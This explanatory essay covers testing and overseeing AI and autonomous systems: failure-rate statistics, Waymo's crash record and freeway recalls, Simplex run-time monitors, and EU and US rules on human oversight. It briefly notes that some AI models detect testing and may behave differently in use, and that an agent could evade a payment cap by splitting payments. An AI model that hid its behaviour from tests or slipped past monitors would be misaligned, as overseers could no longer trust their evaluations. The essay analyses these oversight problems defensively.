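Suppose a machine fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a given value of *p* makes this chance less than 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tasks is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

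A machine that completes a hundred tasks without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 3%. Showing that it has fewer than one serious failure in a million tasks takes about three million tasks without one, and more if it fails during the test.

| Failures seen in *n* tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Tasks needed to show less than one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
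| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |

An employer whose agent does 200 tasks a day would need 41 years to reach three million tasks. A developer with a thousand such customers would need 15 days, but only if the tasks were independent and varied in the same way as future work. Running one test three million times on the same software mostly repeats the same result.

An update may invalidate part of the evidence. Suppose a new version behaves differently in 1% of tasks and the developer can prove that the other 99% are unaffected. To add no more than one failure per million tasks overall, the system must fail at the changed tasks less than once in 10,000 attempts. Showing this takes 30,000 trials without a failure, a hundredth of the original effort. But retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on almost any task, and a developer who can't tell which tasks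 have changed may have to repeat all the testing.

Some AI models also now suspect when someone is testing them, which weakens test evidence because they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### What Waymo's record can establish

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

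| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The reduction in injury crashes is too large to be due to chance. Waymo's rate amounts to about 180 injury crashes, give or take about 15% by chance, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. Waymo's main adjustment was to raise the human figure, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

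An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found much the same. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than the average human driver over the period as a whole and on the streets where they drove.

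The evidence about deaths is much weaker. American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a machine would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo points out that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and it uses a separate assessment to decide whether each new release is ready. A new version's own record is more informative about common harms than rare ones. If a version has driven 10 million miles with seven injury crashes, its true rate is probably below 1.3 per million miles, far better than the human rate of 3.77. But if it has had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its serious-injury rate is still 0.3 per million miles, which is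 worse than the human rate of 0.21. A comparison of deaths would take 30 times as much driving, and Waymo is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars had driven relatively few miles on freeways. In 2026, its cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the first incidents. On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating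 the software in mid-June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

The problem came back, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It was still working on a fix at the end of the month.

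The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because the crash comparison left out freeways and would not have counted a car that entered a construction zone without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents, but so few incidents offer limited reassurance. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 24% on the collision rate, so nearly one in four such incursions could end in a collision.

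Even that calculation assumes the incidents were independent, which they probably weren't. The thirteen incidents in the first recall report happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software met the same closures. By the same reasoning, a thousand trips past one well-marked closure without an incident add little evidence. Before California reopens the freeways, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For construction zones, the relevant measure is the number of different closures, not miles. About 300 varied closures without an incursion would show a failure rate below 1%.

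Testing a fix before release may not be enough to show that it works, either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo released an update in November 2025, "following successful validation", to stop its cars illegally passing school buses. A year later, the regulator began investigating whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In at least one case, a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information, an error that testing the software alone would not catch.

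Waymo restricted where its cars drive while it looked for a fix, after finding that they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA (2026) lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. Keeping a car off a flooded road works even if nobody yet knows why the software misjudges water, though passengers lose some service.

### A simple controller in reserve

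A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a machine while it is operating and blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed a version called Simplex in the 1990s. The machine has two controllers. One performs well but may be too complex for anyone to verify. The other is simpler and performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the machine safe if it takes over in time. The monitor works out when the simpler controller needs to take over and makes the switch. Sha pointed to a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control rules from the older 747.

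Suppose a learned program flies a drone near an airport boundary that it must not cross. The drone is approaching the boundary at 10 metres a second, and the simple controller only brakes, at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 4), or 12.5 metres.

The monitor has to act earlier than that. It checks the drone's position every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. If the learned program is accelerating the drone at 3 metres per second squared, the drone could travel 4.2 metres in those 0.4 seconds and reach 11.2 metres a second, and it would then need 15.7 metres to stop. The monitor should switch controllers when the boundary is about 20 metres away. At 5 metres a second, the same calculation gives about 7 metres, so a slower drone can work closer to the boundary.

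Simplex is attractive for a machine that keeps changing because engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the braking, but not the learned program. The developer can retrain that program every week without repeating the proof, as long as the drone's weight, brakes and sensors stay the same and the program can't accelerate harder than the proof assumes. However, the proof doesn't show that the drone will do its job, and it fails if the drone's estimate of its position is off by 10 metres. It also doesn't cover a crane that nobody included in the limits.

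Limits are easier to state for an aircraft than for an office agent. Many of an aircraft's dangers depend on a few physical quantities, such as height, speed and distance, which engineers can predict several seconds ahead. The harm an office agent does depends more on what its actions mean. The same command to delete a customer's records may be right if the customer asked for it and disastrous otherwise. Nobody can calculate how close an agent is to leaking a secret the way they can calculate a stopping distance. There may also be no simple action that is always safe, since a monitor that stops an agent halfway through the payroll leaves half the staff unpaid.

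Some limits on office work are still easy to enforce. A monitor can block every payment above £500, and it should also limit the daily total so that an agent can't get round the rule with ten payments of £490. Judging whether a payment is appropriate requires something more like the classifier that reviews coding agents' commands, which is a learned program and much harder to verify than a braking rule.

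### Who checks the checker?

A monitor is a program, so it needs checking too. In 2015, Abbass and colleagues saw no way out of this regress except to accept mistakes and use several overlapping layers of protection to keep them from becoming catastrophic.

Simplex shortens the regress because the monitor can be much simpler than the program it checks. Eventually, what is left to check is small enough for a person to go through the whole proof. But the drone's proof assumes that it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and only measurements can show whether it still can with a worn motor and a strong tailwind. Simplex loses much of its advantage if the monitor learns from experience, because the monitor then needs continual checking too.

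A good numerical argument supports the 2015 answer. Suppose 3,000 clean tasks show that a machine makes serious mistakes less than once in 1,000 tasks. Engineers then cause 3,000 such mistakes on purpose, and the safeguards contain every one. If the machine and the safeguards fail independently, these 6,000 trials are evidence that fewer than one task in a million will end in serious harm, and they are stronger evidence than three million clean tasks would be. If the true rate of serious harm were one in a million, the chance of a clean result would be at most about 0.25% for the 6,000 trials, compared with 5% for the three million tasks. If an update changes only the machine, the engineers might have to repeat only the first 3,000 trials.

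This works only if the staged mistakes resemble real ones, and the layers of protection can easily lose their independence. If three layers each miss 10% of mistakes independently, one mistake in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 1% of mistakes defeat every layer, perhaps because all three use the same incorrect map, at least one in 100 gets through, and a fourth layer using that map would not catch those mistakes either.

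Designers also have to know which mistakes would be catastrophic, and for whom. Abbass and colleagues' crumpling car body is a good example of containment because it works whatever caused the crash and doesn't depend on the car's software. But it mainly protects the people inside, and a construction worker in a closed lane needs the car to stay out of it. If a password leaks, changing it before someone uses it may be the only way to limit the damage. The 2015 answer is therefore sound where safeguards can contain the harm, but where they can't, someone still has to show that the mistake is rare enough.

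Minor mistakes can add up as well. An agent that wrongly refuses 1% of loan applications may never make a decision a monitor would flag as catastrophic, yet after a million applications it has wrongly refused 10,000 people. To find a problem like this, someone has to track results for as long as the agent is in use.

That requires counting the successes as well as the failures. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. The institute's president said that current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. An employer with an office agent similarly needs records of how many tasks each version attempted and how many went wrong. Otherwise, after five incidents, the employer can't tell whether the agent fails five times in a thousand tasks or five times in a million, or whether the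 latest update made it worse.

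## What does the law ask of human supervisors, and who answers when they fail?

Supervising some kinds of AI will soon be a legal duty in Europe. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that came into force in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and managing road traffic. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

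### What Article 14 requires

The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what those people must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
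- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- step in, or stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, at least two people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control. The organisation that uses a system, called the deployer, must choose supervisors with the competence, training and authority to do the job.

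The list describes abilities, which a supervisor can have without using. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because the provider only has to help her stay aware of it. In the experiments described earlier, warning people about a machine's limits did little to change their behaviour. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, because the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A bank that gives its clerks twenty seconds per loan application will probably cause more over-reliance than a provider's warning can correct. The analysis also predicts that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check that the manual mentions automation bias, but would struggle to prove whether a clerk was aware of it.

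### When the duty begins

Article 14 does not apply to any system yet. It was due to start with the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
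| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers blamed the delay on technical standards that weren't ready and on member states that were slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. They also changed the law so that Article 14 no longer covers industrial machinery directly. The Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

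Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless someone later changes their design significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 might never have to comply. If the developer retrains the system every few weeks, the exemption depends on whether those changes count as significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

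The amendment also relaxed a duty already in force. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The US military has had its own policy since 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

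The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a person is in the loop. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated. An operator who can override it is on the loop, but the weapon still counts as autonomous.

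Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The US government has defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The Patriot case partly supports this defence. Waiting for approval might have saved the Tornado, but approval could come too late against a ballistic missile. However, because the policy never states how much judgment is enough, it is hard to show that a commander exercised too little.

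According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no public replacement for the 2023 text seems to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

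CSIS wants the update to treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definitions, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous if an officer picks its targets from a list, even when software compiled the list. The seabed vehicle that sends its supervisor only two of a dozen echoes poses the same problem, but here the software is filtering people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also thinks the definitions should be updated, but not rewritten from scratch.

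### The UN talks

International rules are further off. In November 2026 the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, met in Geneva. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions there require consensus, and the United States and Russia were reluctant.

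*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the states agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years, after some governments objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president expects the talks to determine which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which need regulation. Diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

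The talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and governments describe the human role in different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states called for in September 2025.

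### What would make human control meaningful?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known answer in 2018, proposing two conditions they called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

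Suppose a road tunnel has one lane, which changes direction during the day. An AI system runs the signals at both ends, and a supervisor watches by camera with a button that turns both signals red. The system gives the cars at the north end a green light while a motorcycle is still coming from the south, and the supervisor has two seconds to press the button before the first car enters.

Suppose the sensors count cars well but often miss motorcycles. The system fails the tracking condition because it responds to the length of the queue and not to the most important reason for having signals. It may also fail the tracing condition, even with dozens of people involved. Perhaps the engineer knows that the sensors miss motorcycles but thinks the tunnel is closed to them, while the road manager knows that motorcyclists use the tunnel but not that the sensors miss them. Nobody then understands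 enough for responsibility to be traced to them, least of all the supervisor if neither the engineer nor the manager told her.

On this account, a stop button is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for meaningful control. A tunnel could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching if its signals cannot turn green until a barrier has confirmed that the lane is empty. Many states that use the phrase want a person much closer to the decision, so they may not accept this reading for weapons. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons are relevant when people disagree, or how well a system must respond to them.

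### One supervisor, one button, two seconds

In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues identified four conditions a supervisor must meet to be effective: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The tunnel supervisor partly meets each one.

| Condition | What she has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A button that turns both signals red | Delays in the video and the signals use up one of her two seconds |
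| Access | A camera view of the lane | A warning that the sensors miss motorcycles |
| Self-control | Training for emergencies | Rest, since she is in the fifth hour of her shift |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent crashes | A manager who doesn't complain about every unnecessary stop |

Meeting three of the conditions doesn't make up for failing the fourth. Better training or a kinder manager wouldn't give her the extra second she needs. Drivers took more than two seconds on average in the takeover experiments described earlier. She might be faster with a finger on the button, but she would still have to recognise the motorcycle and realise what the green light means.

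Article 14 covers power and access fairly well, and its item on automation bias touches on self-control. The article doesn't address the supervisor's intentions, though a supervisor whose bonus depends on traffic flow has a reason to hesitate.

She could do much more if the system kept both signals red whenever the cameras and the sensors disagreed. She would then have half a minute to look at the lane.

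### Does a token supervisor do harm?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 policies on government use of algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect. Officials may still adopt a flawed algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because a person will be checking it.

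The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how that supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone" after an accident. The nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples included the crew of Air France 447.

Suppose the tunnel system wrongly shows a green light 20 times a year, and the supervisor has time to prevent only two of these errors. The other 18 will be recorded as times when a trained supervisor had a working button and didn't press it. If one of them leads to a death, the operating company can truthfully say that a supervisor was on duty.

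Some supervisors, including the safety driver in Tempe, deserve part of the blame. An attentive driver there would probably have had time to react. To assign blame fairly, investigators have to determine what a rested, attentive person could have done in the same seat, and hold the supervisor responsible only for falling short of that.

European guidance has moved towards Green's view. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The guidance warns that adding a person does not by itself improve decisions, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability. It defines effective oversight by its results, such as less harm and fairer decisions. It does not interpret the law, so a company can ignore it without penalty.

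Much of the guidance describes mistaken assumptions and illustrates each with a case. One is that a decision isn't automated if a person makes it in the end. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its advice.

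Another assumption is that supervisors have the authority to disagree. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

People can also lose rights when human supervision is only a token. If a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, EU data protection law generally entitles that person to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. A lender might try to avoid these obligations by having a clerk approve every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

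### What a named person still provides

Defenders of human oversight reply that supervisors do more than catch errors. A named person can be made to explain a decision, which gives the public some accountability, and a rejected applicant can appeal to her. She may also know things that no database contains, for example that a factory closed last month and half the town missed a loan payment.

This is a good reply, and most of the evidence about vigilance and fatigue doesn't count against it, because none of these jobs has to be done in two seconds. An appeal officer can spend an hour on one case. She also sees a better selection of cases than a monitor does, since people who think a decision is wrong are more likely to complain. But the reply justifies a different kind of supervisor from the one with the button. It also depends on the supervisor having authority, which Ofqual's advisers lacked,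 because a clerk who can hear an appeal but not change the result provides little more than a name.

Accountability should also reach the people who chose the system. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get democratic approval. In the tunnel, the manager who bought the sensors would have to justify that choice while there was still time to buy better ones.

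The AI Act goes some way in this direction by fining providers and deployers, rather than the employee at the screen, for breaking its oversight rules. For a large company, the fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A revised EU directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will also let injured people claim compensation from the makers of defective software without proving negligence. But neither law stops a prosecutor from charging the supervisor under ordinary criminal law, or an employer from dismissing her.

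### Can anyone meet these duties for AI agents?

Whether Article 14 covers an AI agent depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that repairs software usually isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants is. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to sort job applications may unknowingly take on a provider's legal duties, including designing the oversight. Lawmakers did consider agents in 2026, since the amending law lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies that inspection bodies can qualify to assess.

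Some of the abilities the law requires supervisors to have are hard to provide when the system is an agent. An update can change the limits that the supervisor has to understand, nobody can reverse a leak, and an agent halfway through a payroll may have no safe state to halt in.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose dividing oversight into three layers. In real time, someone corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. At the systemic level, developers or experts review results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the third layer, compliance staff enforce the law and contracts. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and they warn that bad designs can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

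One layer is rarely enough. Suppose a recruiter's agent rejects 380 of 400 applicants, 19 of them wrongly. The recruiter has time to reread 40 randomly chosen rejections. If she recognises every mistake she reads, she has about an 89% chance of finding at least one, so she will probably learn that the agent has a problem. But on average she will find only two of the 19. The other 17 applicants must appeal or depend on somebody rerunning the whole batch with a corrected agent.

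Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and a template for documenting oversight, but they haven't shown that organisations using them have fewer accidents. They also consider it an open question what should happen when effective oversight is impossible.

The wording of Article 14 supports two answers to that question. On a strict reading, providers must design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, so they cannot legally sell an agent for high-risk uses if nobody can follow what it does. A more lenient reading relies on the phrases that tie oversight to what is "appropriate and proportionate" and technically feasible. Under that reading, a log, a stop button and a trained employee would be enough. No court has had to choose between the two because the duty doesn't start until December 2027.

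The strict reading fits the article's purpose better, since oversight that can't reduce risk protects nobody. It also wouldn't necessarily keep agents out of recruitment. The recruiter's agent could hold every rejection for a week before sending it, and the provider could plant known mistakes among the rejections to measure how many a recruiter finds in that time. The same test would be much harder to pass with an agent that has to reject people within seconds.
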